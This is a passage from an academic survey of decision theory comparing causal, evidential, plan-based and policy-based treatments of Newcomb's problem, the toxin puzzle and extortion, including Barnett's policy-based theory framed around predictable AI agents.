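Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, reaches similar verdicts by asking how much better or worse than the alternative the agent would expect each option to be if it chose that option. In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death correctly predicts 90% of trips to Damascus but only 60% of trips to Aleppo. Someone who goes to Aleppo expects to do 2 worse than they would have done in Damascus, while someone who goes to Damascus expects to do 8 worse than they would have done in Aleppo, so Gallow recommends Aleppo.

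With three or more options, such comparisons can run in a circle. David James Barnett accepts the circle, while Gallow drops the weakest comparison in it, a method from voting theory. Abelard Podgorski's theory also builds on pairwise comparisons. All of these authors two-box. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow states the principle they share: if one of two options would score higher whichever of them the agent chose, the agent must take it. Gallow lists Wedgwood, Barnett, Podgorski, Skyrms, Joyce and Arntzenius among those who accept this principle.

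The restriction to two options matters. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can also walk away with nothing, and the benchmark is the average of all three payoffs. One-boxing now scores about 299,700 and two-boxing 34,000. The third option, which nobody would take, lowers the benchmark much more when the opaque box is full, and one-boxing scores higher because the one-boxer is probably in that state. Wedgwood notices the general problem, though he doesn't use this example, and rejects the simple average because the mere availability of insane options shouldn't affect what it is rational to do. Another possible benchmark is the best payoff available in each state, which gives two-boxing a score of 0 and one-boxing −1,000.

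*Loopy Decisions* calls these proposals "hindsight decision theory" and argues that the Newcomb objection to evidential theory applies to them just as strongly. Gallow's traveller seems to support this argument, because he prefers going to Aleppo for what the choice indicates, even though going there doesn't make Death any less accurate.

### Arntzenius's principle

Arntzenius (2007) takes a maxim from Edith Piaf's song about regretting nothing: a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. The formal version, *Desire Reflection*, says that how desirable something is to you now should equal your present expectation of how desirable it will be to you later:

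$$\mathrm{Des}_{1}(X)=E_{1}\big(\mathrm{Des}_{2}(X)\big)$$

Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version, according to which updating on new evidence alone should never produce a mismatch. The argument for it is that a later self who differs from you only in knowing more is like a well-informed friend, whose advice you should take.

Evidential agents don't meet this condition. Suppose an agent types its Newcomb choice into a computer and then sees inside the opaque box before anyone carries out the instruction. It doesn't quite trust its memory of what it typed. Beforehand, it values one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. But it also knows that once it has looked, it will hope it typed "both", whatever it sees, because taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more.

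A causal agent avoids the mismatch. If each hypothesis *K* about the causal situation, together with an act, settles the outcome, then learning something can change only the credences in the *K*s. Averaged over everything the agent might learn, those credences come out where they started:

$$\sum_I P(I)\sum_K P(K\mid I)\,u(K\wedge A)=\sum_K P(K)\,u(K\wedge A)=U(A)$$

An agent whose credence in the million is 0.5 values taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000. After looking, the agent will value them at 1,000,000 and 1,001,000, or else at 0 and 1,000, and these average to the same figures. Arntzenius concedes that Egan's cases still produce regret, and adopts a deliberational theory to handle them. Gallow notes in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that this theory, unlike those of Skyrms and Joyce, requires the best of the available equilibria, whatever credences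 the agent starts from. That requirement would favour one-boxing if one-boxing were an equilibrium, but it is not one.

It is doubtful that rationality requires Desire Reflection. In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz imagines a lottery in which a one-dollar ticket gives a 50% chance of winning $1,000, while someone without a ticket has a 0.0001 chance of winning through an administrative error. Mary rationally buys a ticket and then forgets whether she did. She hopes she did, but once she learns whether she won, she will hope she didn't, since by then the ticket could only have cost her a dollar. Her desires violate the principle without being irrational. *Regrets?* (2009) similarly argues that someone who can't remember yesterday's Newcomb choice should hope to have one-boxed, but after hearing what was in the boxes should hope to have two-boxed. If hopes can rationally change in this way, an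 argument from better-informed selves can't by itself show that it is irrational for the desires behind our choices to do the same.

Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, offers a replacement principle about which option is more choiceworthy. If you would prefer *A* to *B* whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer *A* to *B* now. In Newcomb's problem, the question is what the opaque box holds, and you would prefer to take both boxes whatever the answer.

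In Arif Ahmed's counterexample, a soldier can spend money on armour or on drink before a battle, and a time-traveller reveals whether the soldier will survive. Ahmed argues that armour then seems a waste either way, though it was obviously worth buying without the news. Schwarz replies that a soldier who hears "you will die" and skips the armour should suspect that the armour would have prevented the death. This reply seems right, and it also applies to early binding. An agent that learns on Monday that its box will be full on Wednesday shouldn't conclude that binding is pointless, because binding may be what fills the box.

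Arntzenius also answers the complaint that causal agents end up poorer, using a case in which evidential agents end up poorer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the bettor will win it. An evidential agent prefers winning 2 to winning 1 if told it will win, and losing 1 to losing 2 if told it will lose. So it always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal agent bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average.

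Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, draw on Michael Dummett's discussion of when it is coherent to believe in backward causation to argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They also argue that the example averages returns over the wrong population of acts. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed later put a similar point in terms of the agent's evidence, arguing that among bettors who have heard that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. Schwarz answers that sorting people by their evidence presupposes evidential theory, just as sorting them by what is in the box presupposes causal theory, and that neither side has a neutral reason for its sorting. If so, comparing average winnings can't settle which agents chose well, though an agent can still use the comparison to decide which commitments to make before the evidence date.

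### The change of mind between Monday and Wednesday

Suppose the Newcomb predictor takes its evidence on Tuesday and the agent chooses on Wednesday. On Monday, a causal agent would pay up to 799,000 to make sure it one-boxes. It knows that by Wednesday it will want both boxes. This looks like the sort of foreseeable reversal that Arntzenius's principle rules out.

On Monday, though, the agent wants to *bind itself*, because binding affects what the predictor finds on Tuesday. Binding also means one-boxing on Wednesday, which the agent sees as a drawback. Even on Monday, it thinks it would be 1,000 richer still if it could bind itself, pass inspection and then get free in a way the predictor had no chance of detecting. Its view of Wednesday's act, taken alone, hasn't changed. On Wednesday, a bound agent would pay up to 1,000 for its release, but it doesn't regret Monday's decision, which probably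 put the million in the box.

A mismatch appears only if the agent evaluates Wednesday's choice on Monday as though the binding came with it. The hypotheses to hold fixed are then that the predictor will read the agent correctly or misread it. The results differ sharply from those of an unbound agent on Wednesday, which expects to take both boxes and so has a credence of 0.1 in the million:

| Hypotheses held fixed | One box | Two boxes |
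|---|---|---|
| Monday's: the predictor will read me correctly, or misread me | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| Wednesday's: the box is full, or empty | 100,000 | 101,000 |

The value of one-boxing falls by 800,000 because one set of hypotheses replaces another once the agent can no longer affect the prediction. On this way of scoring, the agent therefore violates the full version of Desire Reflection. It still satisfies the weak version, unless learning what day it is counts as evidence.

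Arntzenius supports the full version with the example of a customer who pays 10 cents to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, and the next day pays another 10 cents to change it back. The customer ends up with the original order and 20 cents less. An agent that pays to be bound on Monday and pays again to be released on Wednesday differs from this customer, because the predictor examined the agent while it was bound and has probably filled the box. If the predictor could foresee the release, the binding was never worth buying. Gallow accepts that a series of rational choices can lead causal agents that can't bind themselves to predictable ruin, and compares this to a tragedy of the commons among one person's successive selves.

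The table also suggests that an agent could avoid the reversal altogether by still using Monday's hypotheses on Wednesday and taking one box. This is consistent with the averaging argument. "Read correctly" or "misread", together with an act, determines the outcome just as "full" or "empty" does, so an agent that always used these hypotheses would also satisfy the weak principle.

Something else must therefore determine which hypotheses to use. Arntzenius proposes that one should normally choose hypotheses that one expects to be uncorrelated with one's acts. His example is Harry, who is choosing between the same two bets without a predictor. If Harry considers the hypotheses "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", he will back the Yankees. If he considers "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" instead, the Red Sox bet will look a dollar better under each, so he will take it and lose an average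 of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius says the second pair is bad because it is correlated with Harry's choice of bet.

Applied to Newcomb's problem, this advice counts against two-boxing, because "full" and "empty" are correlated with the agent's choice, while "read correctly" and "misread" are not. Arntzenius treats the problem as an exception and insists on using "full" and "empty". The exception is reasonable, because on Wednesday whether the predictor was right depends on what the agent does, much as whether Harry wins depends on which bet he places. Monday's hypotheses also give absurd values once the agent looks in the box. An agent that had thought itself equally likely to choose either way could see that the box is empty and still value taking it at 900,000. But these reasons concern what the agent can affect and don't involve regret.

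Even an agent willing to keep its older hypotheses would benefit only if they dated from before the predictor examined it. If the predictor had examined the agent on Sunday, the agent could no longer influence the prediction by Monday, so its hypotheses on Monday would already be "full" and "empty". Keeping those until Wednesday would lead it to take both boxes.

### Looking back from the end of the plan

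Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, starts from the fact that people make partial plans in advance and fill them in later. Such a planner needs to know when to keep an intention after its preferences change. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, describes the two views that Bratman rejects. "Resolution" ties agents too firmly to their plans, even when they now rank their options differently. "Sophistication" can't explain why an agent should sometimes keep an intention against its current ranking.

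Under Bratman's no-regret condition, an agent that now prefers something else still has reason to keep to its plan if it expects that, at the end of the plan, it would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having given it up. Suppose a pianist has resolved not to drink before performing. At dinner the pianist prefers drinking wine to playing well, but would regret drinking it by the end of the night, so the condition supports keeping the resolution.

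In the toxin puzzle, by contrast, Bratman's condition doesn't support drinking. An agent that has won the 10,000 and then doesn't drink the toxin is 500 better off at the end of the plan than if it had drunk, so it has nothing to regret. An agent that foresees this at midnight can't form the intention that would win the prize. It may well regret missing out on the money, but it would be regretting that it hadn't intended to drink, and drinking the next day wouldn't help.

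The same holds for a plan to one-box. Someone who made the plan on Monday, passed the predictor's examination and then took both boxes on Wednesday will later see that taking both gained them an extra 1,000. The pianist's case is different because breaking the resolution leads to a poor performance. In Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, the plan has already had all its good effects by the time the agent breaks it.

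### Threats

A victim who has received a committed threat would do 900 worse by refusing than by paying and would regret it, so paying is the only ratifiable option. Desire Reflection also supports paying, since the victim has nothing further to learn about the threat. Bratman's condition doesn't support refusal either, because a victim who had planned to refuse but pays ends up 900 better off. That could change if paying once invited further demands, but a standard causal agent already counts those demands among the effects of paying.

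The interval after the threatener has taken its evidence, but before the victim hears anything, is less obvious. With a 99% accurate threatener, the victim's decision is good evidence of whether a threat is coming:

| Victim's decision | Chance of a threat | Expected loss | Expected loss if it switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay if threatened | 0.99 | 99 | 990 |
| To refuse if threatened | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

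Victims who decide to pay expect to lose 99, and those who decide to refuse expect to lose far less. But each victim who decides to refuse could expect to save another 9 by switching, while those who decide to pay have no such regret. Only paying is ratifiable, and Wedgwood's rule also favours it, by 445.5 to −4.5.

Binding oneself to refuse is ratifiable before the evidence date, because it affects the threatener's evidence. One bound victim in a hundred will still receive a threat and regret having bound itself, but the expected loss of 10 already includes these cases.

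On our four questions, the regret rules do no better than longer deliberation. They let the agent choose an act, or in Bratman's case whether to go on with a plan, and in the cases that matter here the agent chooses after the evidence date. Under these rules, the agent should take both boxes and pay, and seeing the million or the threat doesn't change that. A standard causal agent could follow all of them in Newcomb and extortion cases already under way, since none would cost it the 1,000 or the 900. It would refuse only the simple-average rule that Wedgwood rejects, under which an agent that can walk away should take one box however old the prediction is.

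## Can the agent choose a plan or policy in place of an act?

The agents discussed so far take both boxes because they are choosing an act after the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. A plan to one-box, made before the prediction, would help get the box filled, but the agent would have to carry out the plan when it could bring no further benefit. Economists and philosophers debated such plans long before causal decision theorists tried to build them into their decision rule.

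### Sophisticated and resolute choice

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose priorities shift over time, so that they later want to change a plan they like today. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what its later selves will do and considers only plans that those selves will carry out. Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, calls this limit the consistency constraint and fully accepts it. Strotz also discussed binding oneself in advance. Spohn counts this as the same method, since an agent that binds itself ensures that its later self will do what the plan requires.

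The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that sophisticated choosers often do worse than they need to. His *resolute* chooser decides on a whole course of action and carries it out without reconsidering.

In the toxin puzzle, a sophisticated chooser does no better than a standard causal agent. The sophisticated chooser foresees that it won't drink, so it can't plan to drink, and it gets nothing. A resolute chooser compares whole plans. Intending to drink and drinking is worth 9,500 (the prize of 10,000 less 500 for the illness), and doing neither is worth 0. Winning the prize and then skipping the toxin would be worth 10,000, but nobody can plan to skip the toxin while intending to drink it. So the resolute chooser forms the intention, wins the prize and drinks.

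Critics doubt that an agent can choose a plan in place of an act. As Spohn reports the objection, nothing holds the agent to the plan, so the agent has to follow it through by willpower alone. He suggests treating midnight to afternoon as one long step with a single choice, but concedes that this may look like cheating, because one has to examine the smaller steps first to know which to merge.

David Gauthier, another defender of keeping to plans, proposed in 1994 that an agent should continue with a plan as long as it expects to do better by continuing than if it had never adopted the plan. A plan to drink the toxin passes this test, because the agent expects 9,500 by continuing and would have expected 0 without the plan. A plan made on Monday to take one opaque box on Wednesday also passes, with 900,000 compared to 101,000. But a victim who planned to refuse extortion and then receives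 a committed threat will lose 1,000 by continuing, and would have lost only 100 with no plan. By Gauthier's test the victim should give in, so a threatener who knows that the victim uses the test has little reason not to make the threat. Gauthier accepted the matching result for threateners, who he thought shouldn't carry out a threat that has failed.

Both versions of resolute choice concern whether to *keep* a plan. If the predictor looked at the agent on Sunday and the agent first makes a plan on Monday, the plan with the best effects is to take both boxes, and a resolute agent will carry it out.

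### Ranking one's future selves

Spohn, in *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, objects that all existing approaches divide the agent into stages that each pursue their own interest. He proposes instead that the agent judge which of its possible states of mind are better for making the decision. Spohn (2025), in *Reflective choice*, argues that neither ordinary optimising nor sophisticated choice can handle changes in belief and preference in general, and that the agent also needs a second-order assessment of how favourable each change would be.

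In an example from Spohn's older paper, he has been invited to dinner in the countryside and expects to get drunk. Taking a cab both ways has a disutility of 40, and driving there and taking a cab home has a disutility of 30. Driving both ways has a disutility of 5 as he will judge it when drunk, but 50 as he judges it sober, because he then includes the risk of an accident. If he drives there, he will certainly drive back, so the option with a disutility of 30 is unavailable. He ranks the drunken standpoint as inferior, so he compares 50 with 40 and orders a cab. If he trusted his later valuation, he would compare 5 with 40 and take the car.

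In that version, the agent predicts its later acts as a sophisticated chooser does, but it evaluates them from the standpoint it would have after only the favourable changes. It therefore defers to its better-informed later self if the change is learning something, but keeps its present view if the change is getting drunk or forgetting.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can rewrite itself on Monday into a one-boxer. If the agent considers the rewritten self inferior, because that self will give up 1,000, it values the later one-boxing by its present beliefs and desires. It still rewrites itself if the predictor looks on Tuesday, but declines if the predictor looked on Sunday, so the cutoff stays where it was.

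Ranking the rewritten self as *superior* needn't change this result. If the rewriting alters only the decision rule, the new self has the same beliefs about the box and values money just as much, so it still counts a late rewriting as costing 1,000. The result changes if the rewriting also creates a taste for one-boxing worth more than 1,000 and the agent regards that taste as an improvement. Spohn leaves such rankings to the agent, so his rule doesn't forbid this ranking, but a standard causal agent has no obvious reason to adopt it.

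Spohn does offer a reason for *repeated* Newcomb problems. Looking ahead, an agent may believe that its later choices will be correlated with the predictions of them, yet when it makes each choice it will treat the prediction as independent of what it does. Spohn proposes that an agent who sees this trap should change its utilities until one-boxing has the value it had from the earlier point of view. He admits that this may seem "cheap or miraculous", and that an agent who judges that it should value an act differently may still not be moved to do it. Drinking the toxin, for instance, would still take an effort. Even if the change is possible, it is another kind of rewriting, and by causal standards it helps only in rounds for which the predictor has not yet examined the agent.

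Spohn still recommended taking both boxes in a single Newcomb problem in that paper. He later recommended taking only one box in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, using causal graphs that represent the decision separately from the act.

### Intentions as options

A more cautious change keeps the causal rule but applies it to intentions. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, takes the motivation from Brian Hedden, who observed that agents can be wrong about which acts they can perform. A theory that ranks the acts an agent can actually perform may recommend one the agent doesn't know is possible. A theory that ranks the acts the agent *believes* it can perform may recommend something impossible. An agent is much less likely to be wrong about what it can decide, and Bales takes deciding to be forming an intention. This premise is open to dispute. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*,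 reviews the existing accounts of an agent's options and finds them all unsatisfactory.

Bales borrows an account of intention from Michael Bratman and Richard Holton, in which an agent acts on an intention by default unless it reconsiders, and whether it reconsiders is a matter of habit. Bales proposes a rule of thumb for good habits, which compares how bad abandoning the intention later seemed when the agent formed it (the initial stakes) with how bad keeping it seems now (the later stakes). A rational agent reconsiders if the later stakes are much greater than the initial stakes and keeps the intention if they are much smaller.

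Bales uses this to answer a version of Egan's button case. Lil can press a button that destroys all androids, but only an android would be likely to press it. She is 99% confident that she is human. Destroying the androids is worth 5 and her own death −100, so pressing scores

$$0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times (-95) = 4$$

and refraining scores 0. Once she intends to press, however, she becomes 99% confident that she is an android, and pressing now scores −94. Her life is at stake where before it was only the androids' survival, so she reconsiders and decides to refrain. This makes her human again in her own estimation, but now the later stakes are the smaller ones, so she sticks to her decision. Joyce's theory allows her to do either. Bales adds that a Lil who foresees all this won't bother intending to press, since that would lead to the same result after some wasted effort.

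He doesn't apply the proposal to Newcomb's problem, but it implies that the agent should take both boxes. Once the predictor has looked, intending to take both scores 1,000 more than intending to take one. Forming that intention makes the agent less confident of getting the million but gives it no reason to revise the intention. Likewise, a victim facing a committed threat forms the intention to pay and keeps it.

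The toxin puzzle is a better test, because the intention to drink itself causes the gain of 10,000. In the afternoon the agent would lose 500 by keeping the intention and nothing by dropping it, so good habits lead it to reconsider and pour the toxin away. Bales sees nothing obviously wrong with forming an intention one expects to give up. If the agent could do that here, it would get the full 10,000, more than a resolute chooser gets. The usual view is that it can't form such an intention, and treating intentions as options doesn't settle which intentions an agent can form.

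### Plans scored as wholes

Jack Spencer argues that, in a problem with successive choices, standard causal theories violate a rule of rational preference he calls the Guaranteed Principle. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, traces the violation to an awkward difference in how causal theorists usually value present and future acts.

The Adversarial Offer shows the same mismatch, because on Monday the buyer expects to lose money on a purchase that will look profitable on Tuesday. If the buyer evaluated plans on Monday the way it will evaluate acts on Tuesday, holding the contents of the boxes fixed, it would value a plan to buy the box more likely to contain money at 50 cents or more, so it wouldn't pay 20 cents to cancel the sale. It would then be consistent, but it would still lose 25 cents on average.

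Rothfus's version of causal theory treats present and future acts alike and satisfies Spencer's principle in Spencer's own problem. But Rothfus shows that equal treatment isn't enough to satisfy the principle in every case. It also doesn't help when the predictor has already examined the agent. By then a plan to take one box has the same effects as taking one box, and scores 1,000 less than a plan to take both.

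### The strategy one would have wanted from the start

Meacham goes further and has the agent act as though it had bound itself at the very beginning. His motivating case is Satan's Apple, from the paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne he is criticising. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, starting with ½. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would take only a large finite number of pieces.

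Meacham's rule ranks *comprehensive strategies*, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face, including every state of belief and desire it might be in. The value of a strategy *S* is

$$\mathrm{CoEU}(S)=\sum_w ic(w:S)\,iu(w)$$

where *w* runs over the ways the world might be, and *ic* and *iu* are the agent's initial credences and utilities. On the causal reading, *ic*(*w* : *S*) is the agent's initial credence that *w* would come about if it followed *S*. Meacham called this quantity committal expected utility in a 2009 draft and cohesive expected utility in print. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation. It needs no willpower, and it needn't ever have made a commitment.

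This makes a difference in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor examined an agent last Tuesday, and the agent first hears of such puzzles today. A standard causal agent takes both boxes, because it never bound itself to take one. An agent that follows the causal version of Meacham's rule takes one, because it would have bound itself to do so at the outset. If the predictor finished before the agent was born, the causal version favours two boxes. The evidential version favours one box even when the agent can see the million.

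Meacham admits that some of the rule's recommendations are odd. Under the rule, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar, but expects to drink if she goes, should go. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, and the rule evaluates each strategy as if she will follow it. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

It is also unclear why an agent should care what it thought when it knew almost nothing. Barnett raises this objection in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* and credits Preston Greene with observing that what matters in Newcomb's problem is an earlier time, which needn't be a time when the agent knew less.

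### A policy inside the causal graph

In an Oxford thesis written with AI systems in mind, Barnett proposes *policy-based causal decision theory*. Others may be able to read an AI system's source code or run copies of it, which makes prediction much easier than it is with people. Barnett wants to reach the same verdicts as functional decision theory without relying on its logical links. An agent that supposes its decision function has a different output is supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows in classical logic. So Barnett replaces the function with something physical that has ordinary effects.

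The theory uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's policy to its act and another from the policy to the prediction, which in turn determines what is in the box. To evaluate a change, one sets a variable to some value by hand, leaves its causes alone and works out the effects. A standard causal agent does this to the act. Barnett's agent does it to the policy:

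$$U(a)=\sum_o P\big(o \mid do(\text{policy}=\pi_{a})\big)\,u(o)$$

Here *o* is an outcome and π<sub>*a*</sub> is the property of being the kind of agent that does *a* in this problem. At the moment of choice, Barnett's agent gives one-boxing and two-boxing the scores that a standard causal agent gives to binding itself and not binding itself before the evidence date.

The theory counts only a policy's effects, so it differs from evidential theory when an agent gets news about something that no policy influences. Suppose an honest and infallible letter-writer learns whether your house has termites, which would cost you 1,000,000. He writes to you only if exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay him 1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. An evidential agent that gets the letter pays, because paying then proves that the house has no termites. Barnett's agent refuses,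 because its policy affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

The answer depends on when the agent has its policy. Barnett traces the policy back to the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is its original source code, which could be pseudocode on a napkin as long as the working system descends from it. For a person, it is some collection of neurons. Even in a deterministic universe, the policy doesn't go back to the Big Bang, because the early universe led to the decision procedure but didn't implement it. The agent also doesn't control the programmer who wrote the code.

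Barnett illustrates the boundary with two graduate students who each build an agent. If both copy an algorithm from a professor's whiteboard, the policy is the writing on the whiteboard, and each agent's choice of policy affects both agents. If the whiteboard says only to build an agent with your favourite decision theory, and both students happen to write the same algorithm, there are two policies and neither agent affects the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, the first pair cooperate because they share a policy. The second pair don't have that reason to cooperate, even though they also run identical code.

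What counts as part of the policy is less clear for people. A gene that influences someone's decisions without being part of their decision procedure should count as outside the policy, or the theory would give the wrong advice in medical cases like the chewing gum one. Barnett concedes that the choice of where to draw this line in general looks worryingly arbitrary.

Choosing a policy doesn't mean acting as though one had done everything right in the past. In another of Barnett's cases, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but you get $100 off if you preregistered last year. You can't remember whether you did. The best plan would have been to preregister and join, but if your credence that you preregistered is *p*, joining now is worth 100*p* − 50 dollars. Barnett's agent joins only if *p* is at least one half, as a standard causal agent would. Barnett argues that an agent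 unsure of its past act can't treat that act as part of the policy it is choosing.

### Setting aside what one has seen

The theory's strangest case is the Curious Benefactor, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov introduced as "counterfactual mugging". A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for 5 dollars. If it lands heads, he gives you 1,000,000 dollars, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains the arrangement and asks for the money. Causal and evidential agents both keep their 5 dollars because they can no longer get the million.

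Barnett's agent had its policy before the toss, so it could score its options in two ways. If it uses the fact that the coin landed tails, paying simply costs 5. If it scores policies as though the coin were still in the air, being a payer is worth

$$\tfrac12\times(-5)+\tfrac12\times 1{,}000{,}000=499{,}997.50$$

and being a refuser is worth nothing. Barnett chooses the second way and generalises it. When scoring policies, the agent ignores whatever it has observed between acquiring its policy and acting. It still *acts* on those observations, because a policy can require one thing on tails and another on heads.

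Barnett admits to "no compelling argument" for paying in this case, and supports the general rule with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. Someone stranded in the desert promises a passing driver a large reward on reaching home, but can't lie convincingly. A causal agent in this position knows that once home it will keep the money. The driver can tell this from the agent's face and leaves it in the desert. Barnett's agent doesn't use the fact of its rescue when it scores policies, so it will pay once home, and the driver therefore believes its promise.

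This is a good reason to want such a policy before meeting the driver. But a standard causal agent also wants the policy and would bind itself to it if it could. Barnett's rule requires a reason to pay for an agent that is already at home and never bound itself, and the example doesn't provide one.

### When the threat arrives

In the extortion case, choosing a policy before the threatener gathers its evidence works like binding oneself early. If the threatener is 99% accurate and gathers its evidence on Tuesday, every theory that lets the victim choose a policy on Monday and keep it favours refusing. If the threatener is 90% accurate, the same theories favour paying.

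If the threatener took its evidence on Sunday, a policy that the victim adopts on Monday can't deter anything. The theories now disagree, because some of them date the victim's policy to long before Monday. The table gives what a victim with no outside means of binding does on receiving a threat, at 99% accuracy:

| Theory | Victim plans on Monday, threatener looks on Tuesday | Threatener looked on Sunday, victim first considers the matter on Monday | Threatener finished looking before the victim existed |
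|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Resolute choice (McClennen) | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Options as intentions | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Cohesive expected utility (causal) | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Policy-based causal theory | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

In the middle column, a causal theorist will object that refusing is just a costly act, and that calling it a policy doesn't recover the 900, because the threat has already been made and the victim can't undo it. This objection doesn't affect Bales's or Rothfus's theory, since neither gives the victim a reason to refuse. McClennen can agree with the objection if the plan was made on Monday, and add that a victim who made the plan earlier is only carrying it out. In the older paper, Spohn accepted the corresponding point about a single Newcomb problem, where he said the causal independence of the prediction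 "looks unshakeable".

Meacham replies that the objection assumes what it needs to prove. If "reasonable" means whatever maximises expected utility by the victim's current credences, then refusing is unreasonable by definition. If it means what Meacham's rule prescribes, the victim is already being reasonable. The choice between the rules has to rest on which gives better verdicts across cases. This is a fair defence against a charge of incoherence, but it won't persuade a causal theorist who thinks the victim should pay in this very case.

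Barnett answers the charge of changing the problem by pointing out that the theory still ranks acts and only scores them differently. Faced with the objection that only the actual world matters, Barnett is prepared to accept the theory's counterintuitive consequences. The thesis also discusses Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail Problem, a published case very close to the one in the middle column. A researcher has obtained an AI agent's original source code and may release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent 150 dollars each unless the agent pays 100 dollars. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher has the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it always refuses to pay.

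If the chance of the virus is *p*, a standard causal agent expects to lose 150*p* by rewriting itself to refuse and 100*p* by leaving itself alone, so it leaves itself alone and pays when the virus comes. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a causal agent choosing policies would also pay, since its choice can't affect a copy that the researcher already holds. Barnett replies that the agent's policy *is* the original source code, from which the copy was made. If the agent chooses to refuse, then its code already led to refusal when it was copied, and the researcher would have seen this and would not have used the virus.

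Barnett supports this by arguing that an agent free to choose its act in every problem is in effect free to choose its policy, since a policy is just a collection of such choices. But that freedom covers only what the agent does from now on. The researcher read code that somebody wrote earlier, and the agent's present deliberation is an effect of that code. A standard causal agent will agree that different code would have prevented the blackmail, but will deny that anything it decides now can affect the code the researcher read.

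## Can the decision itself be a cause of the prediction?

Barnett's theory has to treat an agent's present deliberation as a choice of source code that somebody else has already read. Spohn's later proposal relies on the more ordinary idea that people often decide well before they act, and that a decision is a state of mind others may be able to detect. If the predictor detects it, the decision is a cause of the prediction, and a causal theorist can count the million among the decision's effects.

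Spohn makes this case in his 2012 paper *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 and had accepted the usual excuse for why causal agents end up poorer, that nobody can help it if irrationality is rewarded. He later came to find this "self-pitying". The first version of his argument, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), also raises a worry about playing Newcomb's problem once a day for a hundred days. A standard causal agent will take both boxes on the last day, and a good predictor knows this. The agent therefore has nothing to gain by taking only one box the day before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first day. The agent ends up with $100,000, when $100 million was on offer.

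### Causal graphs and the standard Newcomb problem

Like Barnett, Spohn uses causal graphs. His variables are specific and dated, such as what a particular agent does on Wednesday, so the arrows from causes to effects normally run forward in time. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it.

The *Markov condition* connects the graph to probabilities. Once you know the values of a variable's parents, you can learn nothing more about it except from the things it influences. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, so the barometer helps you forecast a storm, but not if you already know the pressure.

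To an onlooker, an act has causes like any other event. But the agent is about to choose the act, so it deletes every arrow into the act in its causal graph and works out the consequences from there. Spohn calls this *truncation*, a term he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. After truncation, anything the act doesn't influence is probabilistically independent of it. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute between causal and evidential theorists comes down to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings it about. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, develops their suggestion that causal decision theory is about such interventions.

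Spohn bases truncation on two principles, which he regards as defining the kind of causal theory he prefers. The first, "no probabilities for acts", is that an agent choosing between acts does not use credences about which one it will perform. The second, "acts are exogenous", is that acts have no parents in the graph the agent uses to choose. It follows from the first, because giving an act parents means giving it a probability conditional on them.

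The standard graph of Newcomb's problem has three nodes, for the act, the prediction and the money. The act and the prediction each have an arrow to the money, but there is no arrow between them. The agent must therefore have the same credence that the million is in the box whichever act it considers, so standard causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes.

If the graph also had an arrow from the act to the prediction, nobody would dispute that the agent should take one box. Read literally, though, the arrow would mean that Wednesday's choice affects Tuesday's prediction, which the story rules out. Spohn argues that the arrow belongs in the graph but shouldn't be read literally.

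### The decision as a separate variable

Spohn distinguishes three kinds of node. An *act node* represents something the agent does, and an *occurrence node* represents something outside the agent's direct control, such as the prediction. A *decision node* represents the agent's whole state of belief, desire and intention, which causes the act. Most of the literature uses only the first two kinds and calls act nodes "decision nodes", which hides the difference between a decision and the act it causes.

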